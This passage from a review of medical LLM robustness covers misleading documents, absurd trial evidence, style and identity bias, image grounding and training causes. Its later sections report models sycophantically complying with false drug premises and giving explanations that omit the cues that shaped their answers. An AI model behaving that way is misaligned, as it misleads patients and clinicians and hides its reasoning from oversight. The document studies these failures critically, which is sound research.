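| 50% | +20.4 | +10.4 |
| 25% | +33.4 | +14.4 |

These gains would be hard to reproduce in a hospital. Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each condition, using examples with known answers, but a system in use has no label showing whether its only document is wrong. They also trained a detector on a substitute signal, a large fall in confidence compared with when the model was given only the correct document. This detector was worse than raw confidence at identifying errors in both conditions.

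The small number of questions may also have helped the detector. With 920 pairs on 81 questions, a random split into training and test sets puts most questions in both. The detector uses the text of the question, so it could have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong. Keeping all the pairs on a question in the same set would rule this out.

### When a document describes an absurd treatment

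An incorrect web page may at least be plausible. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested whether models question documents that cannot be true. They took 203 questions that ask whether a treatment improves an outcome, along with reports of the clinical trials that answer them. Then they replaced the treatment's name throughout with one of four things:

- a nonsense word
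- a real treatment for some other condition
- an everyday object, such as a SIM card
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

Nine models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B, answered "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain". They often chose "uncertain" when asked about treatments in which the original drug had been replaced, but once they were given the trial reports, they mostly gave the answer that was right for the original drug, whatever had replaced it. Even when the prompt told them to be sceptical, no model chose "uncertain" more than 13 percentage points more often, on average, than it did with the original reports.

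The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the problem. For poisons and illegal drugs, up to 80% of answers expressed no doubt. One model did write that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment. Another wrote that "SIM card" might mean a flat, absorbable material, and a third calculated the results for the "ladder" group as if nothing were wrong. Mo and colleagues tried having another model flag implausible evidence, and having the model answer from its own knowledge before it read the reports. Both made the models somewhat better at recognizing the problem, but the models still tended to follow the reports.

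The questions ask what the studies show, so "higher" can be an accurate answer even when the report should never guide treatment. "Uncertain" does not quite fit, because the instructions define it as weak or missing evidence. A good reply would state what the report claims, point out that a ladder cannot treat HIV, and refuse to recommend anything on that basis. The results show that models rarely warn about absurd evidence, but they do not measure how often a model would advise a patient to take poison.

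### When is it right to defer to a document?

Bayes' rule explains why a model should respond differently to the four replacements. Suppose the model puts the odds that a new drug beats an older one at 1 to 4, and a favourable trial report is 20 times as likely to appear if the drug is better than if it isn't. The report raises the odds to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, so the model should largely accept it. A nonsense word could be the name of such a drug, so it is reasonable to accept the evidence for it too. If the odds that mustard gas helps patients start at 1 to a million, an equally strong report raises them only to 1 to 50,000. The document is then far more likely to be corrupted or forged than to describe a real medical discovery.

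The model has most reason to defer to a document that is genuine, has not been replaced by a newer version, covers patients like the one being treated, and contains information the model could not have learned in training, such as which antibiotics still work against local bacteria. A document deserves less trust if it contradicts well-established facts. If following a document could cause serious harm, the system should first ask a clinician to check it.

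When a model's own knowledge conflicts with the text it retrieves, always trusting the same source would often give the wrong answer. *CLEAR: Cross-Source Evidence Adjudication for Large Language Models in Medicine* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis in which the two conflicted in 19.2% of cases. The model was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the retrieved text in 52.6%.

### Outdated and contradictory research

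Medical research contains many contradictions even without misinformation. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) tested how these contradictions affect models' answers to six standard questions, for example about side effects, on each of 1,476 medicines sold in Australia. They retrieved summaries of research papers published between 1975 and 2025, and used the official patient leaflets as the answer key. Five models (Falcon3-7B, a very small Gemma 3, GPT-OSS-20B, Med-LLaMA3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B) answered from five summaries at a time, chosen as either the most relevant, the ones that contradicted the others most, or the ones that contradicted them least.

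The main score measures how many words an answer shares with the leaflet. Javadi and colleagues report that it fell by 18.2% on average when the models received the most contradictory summaries instead of the most relevant ones, but their table of results shows a fall of about 12% or 13%.

Most of that fall probably has little to do with contradiction. The least contradictory summaries also lowered the score, by about 9%, and the score with the most contradictory ones was only 3.5% below that. Relevance played no part in choosing either set from the summaries, which may explain most of the loss. Shared wording is also a poor measure of medical accuracy, since an answer can closely resemble the leaflet and still give the wrong dose.

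The study provides weaker evidence about outdated research than its design suggests, because none of the three conditions isolates the age of the summaries, and the formula for choosing the "most relevant" set also favoured newer papers. High contradiction scores were more common among recent papers than among those from before 2000, so preferring new research would not remove the conflicts.

### Two systems designed to handle conflicts

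Chen built ARCagent to answer questions about ME/CFS. It searches 1,706 passages from ten sources and uses a hand-written register of four disputes: graded exercise, cognitive behavioural therapy, diagnostic criteria, and the disease's name. When a question contains phrases linked to a dispute, the software, not the model, checks whether the retrieved sources take different sides. If they do, it instructs the model to present both positions and name their sources.

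Chen tested the system on 1,200 questions, with a small Llama model checking the answers against lists of key points.

| System | All questions | Questions about conflicting guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 alone | 91.1% | 87.6% |
| Grok-4.20 with the simpler form of retrieval | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| ARCagent (Grok-4.20 with the full system) | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 89.7% | 90.4% |

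The simpler form of retrieval made Grok slightly worse, so the rest of the design appears to matter. But Chen created both the register and the benchmark, so the benchmark favors answers that address the disputes in the register. Three medical graduate students rated a sample of answers and scored Grok alone at 94.1% and ARCagent at 93.6%, effectively a tie.

Chen's main example is also less favourable to ARCagent than Chen's description of it. Chen says that Grok on its own failed to mention NICE's prohibition when asked whether doctors still recommend graded exercise, but the printed reply states the prohibition clearly. The reply omits only the disagreement between NICE and IQWiG, which ARCagent does report.

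CLEAR (unrelated to the test of the same name that replaced right answers with "None of the above") needs no register. The model answers once from its own knowledge, once from a fixed medical library and once from a web search, then compares the three answers and their evidence. If the web search contradicts the other two, CLEAR checks whether the new evidence is credible, addresses the question directly and explains why the existing answer is worse. If the conflict remains, it runs another search. It also re-examines an agreed answer that may be out of date.

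Wang, Zhao and Chen tested CLEAR with two models on ten sets of questions. The table shows four of them.

| Questions | o3-mini alone | o3-mini with CLEAR | Qwen-3.5-9B alone | Qwen-3.5-9B with CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 92.4% | 92.7% | 72.2% | 80.0% |
| NEJM-QA (specialist examinations) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 66.6% | 73.7% |
| MedRBench (published patient cases) | 71.3 | 82.4 | 61.1 | 74.7 |
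| HealthBench Hard (health conversations) | 33.3 | 24.2 | 31.8 | 34.4 |

CLEAR helped the weaker model most on the examination questions and made o3-mini considerably worse on the conversations. The large gains on MedRBench are hard to interpret because, with o3-mini, the web search found the original case report for 60.4% of the diagnosis questions and 75.0% of the treatment questions. Wang, Zhao and Chen do not count this as leakage, because the reports did not contain the benchmark's questions and answers. But a published case report normally names the diagnosis and describes the treatment, so CLEAR could often have looked up the answer. The researchers found no such matches for MedQA, NEJM-QA or HealthBench, which makes those results more trustworthy.

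None of the ten sets focuses on conflicting evidence, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well CLEAR settles conflicts, which is its central purpose. In one experiment with Qwen, CLEAR ran 123 extra searches to resolve disagreements and accepted a revised answer after only 12 of them. Running CLEAR on HealthContradict, with the pages in both orders, would test this ability more directly. An independent team could also test ARCagent on disputes that its designer did not choose.

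### When there may be no single right answer

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) tested how models weigh research papers instead of web pages. Each of its 3,602 questions comes with two to four research summaries, and two reviewers confirmed the answers. The study covered eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning switched off and Gemini 3.6 Flash with minimal reasoning. The table shows how often the models' conclusions matched the answer key when the prompt stated what kind of evidence they had and how to handle it.

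| Evidence | Expected answer | Agreement with the key, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Findings agree | combine them | 84–96% |
| Findings differ because the studies had different conditions | state which finding applies | 72–93% |
| Findings conflict and nothing in the summaries explains why | choose the better-supported conclusion and mention the opposing evidence | 4–34% |
| The summaries don't answer the question | say so | 53–100% |

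The very low scores on unexplained conflicts depend heavily on which answer is counted as correct. One question asks how ANP, a hormone from the heart, affects renin, a kidney enzyme that helps control blood pressure. Some rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin, while others found that it inhibits renin. The expected answer is inhibition, so a reply that only reports the disagreement is marked wrong.

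Across all eight models, about 14% of answers to these questions matched the answer key. About 60% named no main conclusion, and 13% chose a different conclusion that one of the summaries supported. Only about 1% misunderstood the evidence, according to the model that classified the failures. The models therefore seldom chose the same conclusion as the reviewers, but these results don't show that they cannot read conflicting studies.

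Zhang, Ma and colleagues have a reasonable case for requiring models to choose one conclusion. They kept only questions on which they considered one conclusion clearly better supported, for example because it came from a randomised trial. A clinician gets little help from a list of opposing studies when one is much stronger. But they acknowledge that other conclusions can have partial support in highly disputed cases. Telling the models to choose raised the share of answers that committed to one conclusion from 10.0% to 20.4%, but agreement with the answer key rose by only 0.9 points. The answers also contradicted themselves more often and contained more claims that the summaries did not support.

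Some disagreements would remain even if everyone read the evidence carefully. Two expert bodies can draw different conclusions from the same trial, as NICE and IQWiG did, because they require different levels of certainty or weigh possible harm differently. Other disagreements remain because the research is unfinished. A test that accepts only one answer in these cases rewards unjustified confidence.

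A fairer test would score several parts of the reply separately, so a reply that said only that "studies disagree" would earn little credit. It would check whether the model identified the exact point of disagreement, attributed each position to the right source, and explained the likely reason for the disagreement. It would also check whether the model said which position has better support, or that neither does, and suggested what the clinician can safely do in the meantime.

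When experts disagree, the answer key can give partial credit for less popular answers, as in the script concordance test. Suppose six of ten specialists favour one conclusion and four consider the question open. Choosing that conclusion would earn full credit, and calling the question open would earn four-sixths. A confident claim that none of the specialists supports would earn nothing.

The test also needs cases where reporting a dispute would be wrong. Otherwise, a model could score well by always hedging. A reply that gives equal weight to NICE's 2007 and 2021 guidelines should lose marks, because the 2021 guideline replaced the 2007 one. ARCagent's tests include a question about pacing, a way of managing activity that its sources do not dispute, and the correct reply mentions no conflict.

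## Do irrelevant details, writing style or patient identity change the advice?

Some changes to a case don't favor any particular answer and shouldn't affect the advice. The woman with a clot in her lung might mention her stamp collection, type in capital letters or have a high income. None of this affects the probability of a clot, so a model that changes its recommendation in response is over-reacting. But it is hard to make a change that is truly irrelevant, and researchers have only partly managed it.

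### Irrelevant facts

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, an Amazon study, took 512 diagnosis questions from MedQA and removed the answer options. They then changed the case descriptions in three ways:

- scattering ten sentences about the patient's everyday life through the text
- replacing words with medical abbreviations
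- rewriting the case as casual speech, with fillers such as "um"

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the extra sentences and the casual versions. A clinician checked 51 cases with each change and found nothing that should affect the diagnosis. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Irrelevant sentences | Abbreviations | Casual rewriting |
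|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.9% | −9.4 | −3.0 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | 35.0% | −6.5 | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40.5% | −5.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.0% | −4.8 | −3.9 | −3.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62.6% | −3.5 | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.0% | −3.3 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 58.7% | −2.4 | −3.1 | −3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | −2.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.9% | −1.5 | −1.8 | −2.1 |
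| Average | 54.6% | −4.3 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

On average, the irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy twice as much as either change of style, but most of that gap comes from the weaker models. For MedGemma 27B and gpt-oss-120b, the irrelevant sentences lowered accuracy slightly less than the other two changes did, although differences of a point or so could be noise. Software inserted the abbreviations automatically, and some were unrealistic, such as "ll wks" for "two weeks" and "tm" for "temperature", so some of the lost accuracy may come from garbled text.

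In further tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Cai and colleagues replaced the ten sentences with blank space of the same length. Accuracy did not fall, so the extra length was not the problem. One irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and five lowered it as much as ten. Ten sentences in a single block lowered it less than ten scattered through the case.

One patient had kidney failure two weeks after doctors passed a catheter into his heart, and the added sentences mentioned that he had chosen granite countertops for his new kitchen. Llama 3.1 8B cited the silica in granite and diagnosed a kidney complication of scleroderma, a disease that hardens the skin. Workers who breathe in silica dust do have a higher risk of scleroderma, but choosing a countertop doesn't expose someone to that dust. gpt-oss-120b labeled the kitchen detail irrelevant and correctly attributed the kidney failure to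 cholesterol that had broken loose during the procedure and blocked small arteries.

Irrelevant text does more harm when it echoes a wrong answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added remarks that took a term from a wrong answer option and used it in a joke or applied it to someone other than the patient. The jokes lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8% for proprietary models and 10.9% for general models with downloadable weights. In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.2 points on the same questions, and 21.1 points with remarks selected for how well they misled another model. It lost only 3.5 points with one of Cai's undirected sentences, but the comparison is rough because Cai's questions had no answer options for a remark to echo.

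### Tone, typing and formatting

Patients' messages to a model vary much more in style than examination questions do. In *The Medium is the Message* (June 2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues made nine changes to about 200 messages, some written for invented cancer patients and others posted on Reddit. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med, all now old, replied to each version. The researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

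The table covers the advice on managing at home. Both columns give the increase over the noise floor, in percentage points.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly changed to less care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "kind of") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
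| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Advice about seeing a clinician or having a test changed less, by about 3 points on average. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, so other kinds of error must have become less common as cases of too little care increased. That shift is usually worse for patients, because wrongly staying at home can cause more harm than an unnecessary visit.

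The two largest effects came from edits that may alter the evidence. A patient who says they "maybe" had a fever gives weaker evidence of one than a patient who says they had it, so a small change in advice could be reasonable. This reasoning does not justify the effect of colourful language. Words such as "really" and "very" make symptoms sound worse, which should lead to more care, yet this edit caused more wrong reductions in recommended care than any other.

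Swapping the patient's gender changed the advice about as often as typing errors did. Yang and colleagues likewise found that a gender edit had little effect beyond that of ordinary rewording. But a change unrelated to gender can affect men and women differently. After the researchers inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

In a separate test of diagnosis, seven of the changes each lowered accuracy on written vignettes by 5 to 9 points. Capitals, typing errors and a gender swap had oddly similar effects, and Cai's casual rewriting lowered newer models' scores by only 2 points. The models may react to any change to the text, or something about how the altered cases were prepared may have affected them all.

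*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (November 2026) found, by contrast, that a patient's style of speech did not change the AI's diagnosis. It used 400 records from a Shanghai hospital, each rewritten in six styles, including simple everyday language, regional dialect and the precise language of a well-informed patient. Each version of each record received 48 model calls, for a total of 115,200. It was an equivalence study, which tests whether a difference is smaller than a limit set in advance, so it is stronger evidence of no effect than an ordinary study that finds no difference.

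Both results may be right. The Shanghai records were complete and had a definite diagnosis, and the wording of the physical examination and past history stayed the same, so each model had plenty of unaltered evidence. The records were also used to test diagnosis, while *The Medium is the Message* tested advice on what to do next.

Advice on what to do may change more easily with wording than the diagnosis does. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 14B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss 20B, all small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. Each model was given six invented emergencies, each in three stages, with instructions worded in 21 ways that varied in politeness, urgency, brevity and attitude to risk. At each stage, the model divided its probability among ten diagnoses and, separately, among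 eight actions such as giving antibiotics or ordering a scan.

Harada measured how much each answer differed from the answer to the neutral wording, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Actions changed more than diagnoses for every model and every set of general instructions. With the basic instructions, gpt-oss 20B averaged a distance of 0.33 for actions and 0.16 for diagnoses. By the last stage, its preferred action differed from its choice under the neutral wording 58% of the time.

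That figure probably overstates the danger. Harada did not compare repeat runs of the same wording, so we don't know how often the answers would have changed by chance. More than one action can also be right. A patient with severe pneumonia needs both oxygen and antibiotics, so a model that moves one ahead of the other has not necessarily changed the care. Some of the wordings, such as a reminder to avoid missing severe illness, could reasonably change what a doctor does without changing the diagnosis.

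### Are human readers steadier?

*The MedPerturb Dataset* compares models with people on similar edits. Thirty-six medical students and four models (GPT-4, the same two Llama 3 models and a larger version of Palmyra-Med) answered the three questions about home care, visits and resources for 800 case descriptions. Three students read each description, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The students recommended managing at home about 37 percentage points more often than the models did.

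The researchers concluded that changes to gender and style affected the models more than the students, but their measure does not establish this. They used mutual information, which captures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. It is low when answers are unstable, but also when they hardly vary from case to case. A model that rejects home care in 98% of cases and never changes an answer after an edit would score only 0.14 bits. A student who recommends home care in half the cases and changes a tenth of the answers would score 0.53 bits and look much steadier. The models did reject home care in nearly every case, so this may explain part of their low score.

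The students reacted more strongly to a change of format. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation based on each vignette, then summarised what the patient had said. Students who read the summaries recommended home care over 30% more often, and tests or other resources 20% less often, than those who read the original vignettes. The models' average recommendations barely changed between the two formats.

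The simulated patient revealed only what the simulated doctor asked about, so a summary could lack an important finding from the original. If one did, the students were right to be less worried, and the models should have changed their advice to reflect the weaker evidence. The models' consistency therefore doesn't by itself show that they did better than the students. Checking which facts each summary kept would show whether important findings were lost.

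### How patients phrase their questions

Real messages combine many of these features. A frightened parent may suggest a diagnosis, describe the family's week and ask three questions at once. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,697 requests for a diagnosis from an online medical service. A model rewrote each one as a short, neutral case description with a single question, leaving out the patient's guesses, emotions and irrelevant details. Five other models then listed possible diagnoses for both versions: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

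The models gave shorter lists of diagnoses for the neutral versions of the message, and more of the diagnoses were plausible. But the lists included fewer of the most likely diagnoses and fewer of the dangerous ones that a doctor must rule out. The models also expressed uncertainty less often and made more claims about the patient that the message did not support. Removing the emotional tone and untidy format had more effect than removing the guesses and irrelevant details.

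This trade-off arises partly because a list of three diagnoses is less likely to include a dangerous one than a list of six. Doctors on the same service also gave short lists. Whether a longer list is better depends on the reader, since it may be a useful reminder for a doctor but alarm a worried patient with unlikely diseases.

The answer key is less certain than an exam's. Three stronger models created it by majority vote. Two clinicians reviewed 50 cases and agreed that in 10 of them, the list of dangerous diagnoses was missing at least one. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other, because many patients had given too little information for a firm opinion.

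In a smaller experiment on 949 MedQA questions, Li, Sanchez and colleagues retold each case in the first person. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy hardly changed, from 59.9% to 59.6%, but 15.2% of its answers did, with about 7.8% going from right to wrong and 7.4% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would have happened on a rerun with the original wording, since the model's temperature was 0.7.

### When should a patient's identity matter?

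Age, sex and ancestry can be medical evidence. Giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of arteries that can cause blindness, almost never occurs before the age of 50, so a new headache is a reason to consider the disease at 75 but not at 25. A woman of childbearing age who has sudden pain low in the abdomen needs a pregnancy test. Sickle cell disease is more common in people whose ancestors came from regions with malaria.

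A detail justifies different advice if it changes the probability of disease, the likely benefit or harm of a treatment, or what is practical for the patient. Suppose a scan is worthwhile when the probability of a serious disease is above 2%. If the same symptoms mean a 1% probability at age 30 and 6% at age 75, only the older patient should have the scan. If two patients differ only in income and both have a 6% probability, both should have the scan.

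Some medical uses of ancestry have no such basis. *Same child, different risk* cites earlier research in which four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race. Even where ancestry is informative, it is often a rough substitute for something a laboratory can test for, such as the sickle cell gene.

In April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a large test of whether patient identity changes models' advice in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that each case had 31 versions with different patient identities and a control with none. The clinical details were the same in every version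 of a case.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises results from nine models, which more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI scans, more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes. These differences appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them.

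The finding on income is the clearest sign of unfair advice, because income doesn't change what a scan would reveal. If a patient might decline a scan because of its cost, the doctor should discuss the cost but still recommend the scan. Homelessness could justify some differences in advice, such as an extra night in hospital for a patient who has no home to rest in, but not an unnecessary invasive procedure.

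The sixfold difference in mental health assessments is harder to judge without the starting rate, since it could mean a rise from 1% to 6% of cases or from 10% to 60%. The label may also have had an effect because it was unusual. A note about a sprained ankle rarely mentions sexual orientation, so including it could suggest that it matters to the case. Testing an equally unusual but harmless label, such as "left-handed", would show how much of the effect comes from the identity itself.

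Other models show different patterns of bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a July 2025 evaluation of three Chinese models, found that Qwen recommended more transfers for uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication. Biases related to education were less common than those related to sex, ethnicity, income or insurance.

Human triage is unequal too. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than white women to receive too low a level of urgency. The models in the *Nature Medicine* study erred toward too much urgency for patients labelled as Black, so they were not simply copying this pattern. The human and model results are not directly comparable, because real patients differ in more than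 race and sex.

A fair test must separate justified differences in advice from unjustified ones before counting errors. Gourabathina and colleagues removed conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian and prostate cancer, which reduced one set of cases from 100 to 61. This helps, but many of the remaining diseases are more common in one sex, so a small change in probability may be correct. It is safer to have clinicians judge both versions of a case, as *Sense and Sensitivity* did.

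The test should also include cases where identity should change the answer, such as sudden abdominal pain in a woman who may be pregnant. Deleting sex from the record would make that case harder to recognise and may not prevent bias. When Gourabathina and colleagues removed all mention of gender and had the models predict it, the advice still differed between patients the models classified as men and those they classified as women.

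### Answering without using the image

Programs that read medical images had a similar problem before LLMs became common. Some classifiers meant to detect a collapsed lung had learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, so they did worse on patients who had not yet been diagnosed than on those who had. Some pneumonia detectors had learned to recognise the hospital from markers on the X-ray, which helped them predict pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals.

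Newer models accept an image together with a written question, so they can also answer from the text without using the image. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested this by removing the images from questions that could not be answered without them. With the images, GPT-5 scored 66.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4%. Without the images, most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, possibly because they had memorised some of the questions or relied on which diagnoses are common. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images, mostly because it declined to answer, which was the right response.

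*Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian examination questions with blank ones. All four models tested gave confident explanations based on visual features they had made up.

Swapping the image is a more demanding test than removing it, because the correct answer changes. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked six systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with one for which the opposite answer was correct. A system that relied on the image would change nearly all of its correct answers, but four of the six kept about half of them. One of the other two answered "yes" whatever the image showed. A medical model given only the question text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that were also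 given the X-rays.

The wording of a question can give away its answer. *SurgCheck* (2026) tested a small model trained on questions about surgical images. On questions about what an instrument was doing, the model scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it. When the researchers reworded the questions to remove the hints, its score with the image fell to 29.7.

A model that ignores the image can also look robust. MedGemma 27B rarely changed its answers when *PSF-Med* rephrased questions about medical images. But it gave the same answer 84% to 89% of the time without the image, and changed only 15% to 22% of its answers when given an image from a different patient.

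Swapping or removing a whole image cannot show whether a model used the relevant part, because the model might be responding to the patient's build or the image quality. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) erased only the lesion and compared this with a similar edit elsewhere in the same image. The models' answers persisted without the lesion. Because a model might react to traces of the editing instead of the missing lesion, the researchers also used unedited images of the same patient with and without the finding.

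## Why are models misled, and what makes them harder to mislead?

Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, then train it to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Each stage may make the model easier to mislead. Most of the evidence for this is indirect, because few researchers can train a large model twice and change only one part of the process.

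### Training on human approval

In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a program called a preference model learns to predict which one they will choose. Developers then adjust the LLM to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the LLM learns to agree. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* points out that assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful.

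*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants on four kinds of task and concluded that how the models were trained was the likely cause. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which preference models rewarded agreement and sycophancy grew with model size and with training to follow instructions. They also cite a medical study in which larger models resisted better, so size does not have a consistent effect.

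*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can comply with a request based on a false claim even when they have the information to reject it. Five models were given requests that treated two names for one drug as two different drugs. For example, a patient might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly in earlier tests, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but it refused only 21 requests.

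A lack of knowledge therefore does not explain the failure. Chen and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after approval training, so their experiment cannot show that this training caused the failure. Lopez and colleagues attribute models' tendency to agree with clinicians to training designed for consumer chatbots, but they did not make that comparison either. Approval training also cannot explain why a drug advertisement or a trip to Nigeria changes an answer, since neither expresses the user's opinion.

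### Training to follow the supplied text

Training on instructions also teaches a model to work from whatever text it receives. People usually want this, since someone who asks for a summary of a trial report does not want the model's own views on the drug. But the same habit may lead a model to accept a false protocol, or a trial report in which a ladder treats HIV.

Huang and colleagues cite evidence that training models to follow instructions amplifies some cognitive biases. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that read medical images, cites a reported trade-off between basing answers on the image and resisting the user's opinion. If that trade-off is general, telling a model to rely more on its input will not fix both problems, because the input includes the user's opinion.

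### Associations learned from text

Some errors probably begin in the first stage of training. Medical writing often mentions malaria alongside travel to Nigeria, so a model learns to connect them. Manoranjan and colleagues cite a study in which models inferred what an invented drug does from the form of its name. This kind of inference works well for real drugs, because many drugs in the same class have names with the same ending.

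Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured a simpler association in six small, older models: Llama-2-7B, Phi-2, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M. The prompts adapted Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment to other groups of countries, again with 10 and 65 as the starting numbers, or anchors. Valencia-Clavijo did not wait for the models to write an answer. He calculated the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, scaled these probabilities so that they added up to 1, and found the average:

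expected answer = (0 × p₀) + (1 × p₁) + … + (100 × p₁₀₀)

Here p₁ is the probability of the answer "1%", and so on. This method detects shifts too small to change a model's written answer. Higher anchors usually raised the expected answer. Across the six models, the median rise was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 points in the original human experiment, although the questions were different.

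Valencia-Clavijo also split each prompt into four parts and tested all 16 combinations to measure how much the anchor contributed to the probability of each answer. This contribution did not always change in the same direction as the answers. In GPT-Neo-125M, the higher anchor often raised the expected answer while its measured contribution fell. The method describes the influence of each part of the prompt, and Valencia-Clavijo does not claim that it reveals the model's internal workings.

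GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-125M showed an anchoring effect without ever being trained on human ratings, so the effect does not require that training. The cause may simply be repetition, because a number that appears once in a text often appears again. Checking whether the added probability fell on exactly 65 or spread over nearby numbers would help distinguish repetition from a broader shift.

### Looking for bias inside the model

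A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, turning the text into long lists of numbers called activations. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues looked for patterns in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B that would reveal a bias before the model answered. They trained a simple classifier to tell biased prompts from neutral ones.

In Huang and colleagues' first attempt, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time because it had learned to detect an extra instruction to think carefully in the neutral prompts. They then gave both versions of the prompt an instruction of the same form, one describing a mental shortcut as reliable and the other describing it as unreliable. The classifier still averaged 97.8% accuracy, but the two instructions used different words, so it may again have detected the wording and not the bias.

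A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the bias shrinks. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between the two sets of activations to get a "direction", then subtracted a multiple of it while the model was working:

new activations = old activations − strength × direction

This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, but the learned directions did only 1.6% better than random ones. A direction learned from one family of biases also worked about as well on the others. Disturbing the activations can therefore reduce biased answers, but the experiment gives little reason to think the researchers had found where a particular bias is stored.

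The method lowered Llama's scores by less than one percentage point on average across 25 ordinary benchmarks, but Qwen lost 19.0 points when the researchers targeted judgement biases, such as anchoring and base-rate neglect. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which companies do not normally give to hospitals that use their commercial models.

### Do written explanations reveal the influence?

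General evidence suggests that clinicians may not be able to spot a misled model by reading its reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations justified the choice on other grounds. Such explanations are called unfaithful because they leave out something that affected the answer.

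In medical tests, too, models often left misleading information out of their explanations. They mentioned the drug advertisement in under a third of their written answers, and they usually didn't mention bare assertions of a wrong answer even when they followed them. Nadkarni and Omar searched 500 model explanations for each version of their cases. When the case included the cue, 59.4% of explanations mentioned it. The share that used language about base rates fell from 39.8% without the cue to 29.4% with it, while the share of wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 16.6% to 40.2%.

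A keyword search cannot distinguish explanations that applied base rates from those that only repeated the prompt's instruction to consider them. When the prompt included that instruction, 52.6% of the models' explanations for cases with a cue contained base-rate language.

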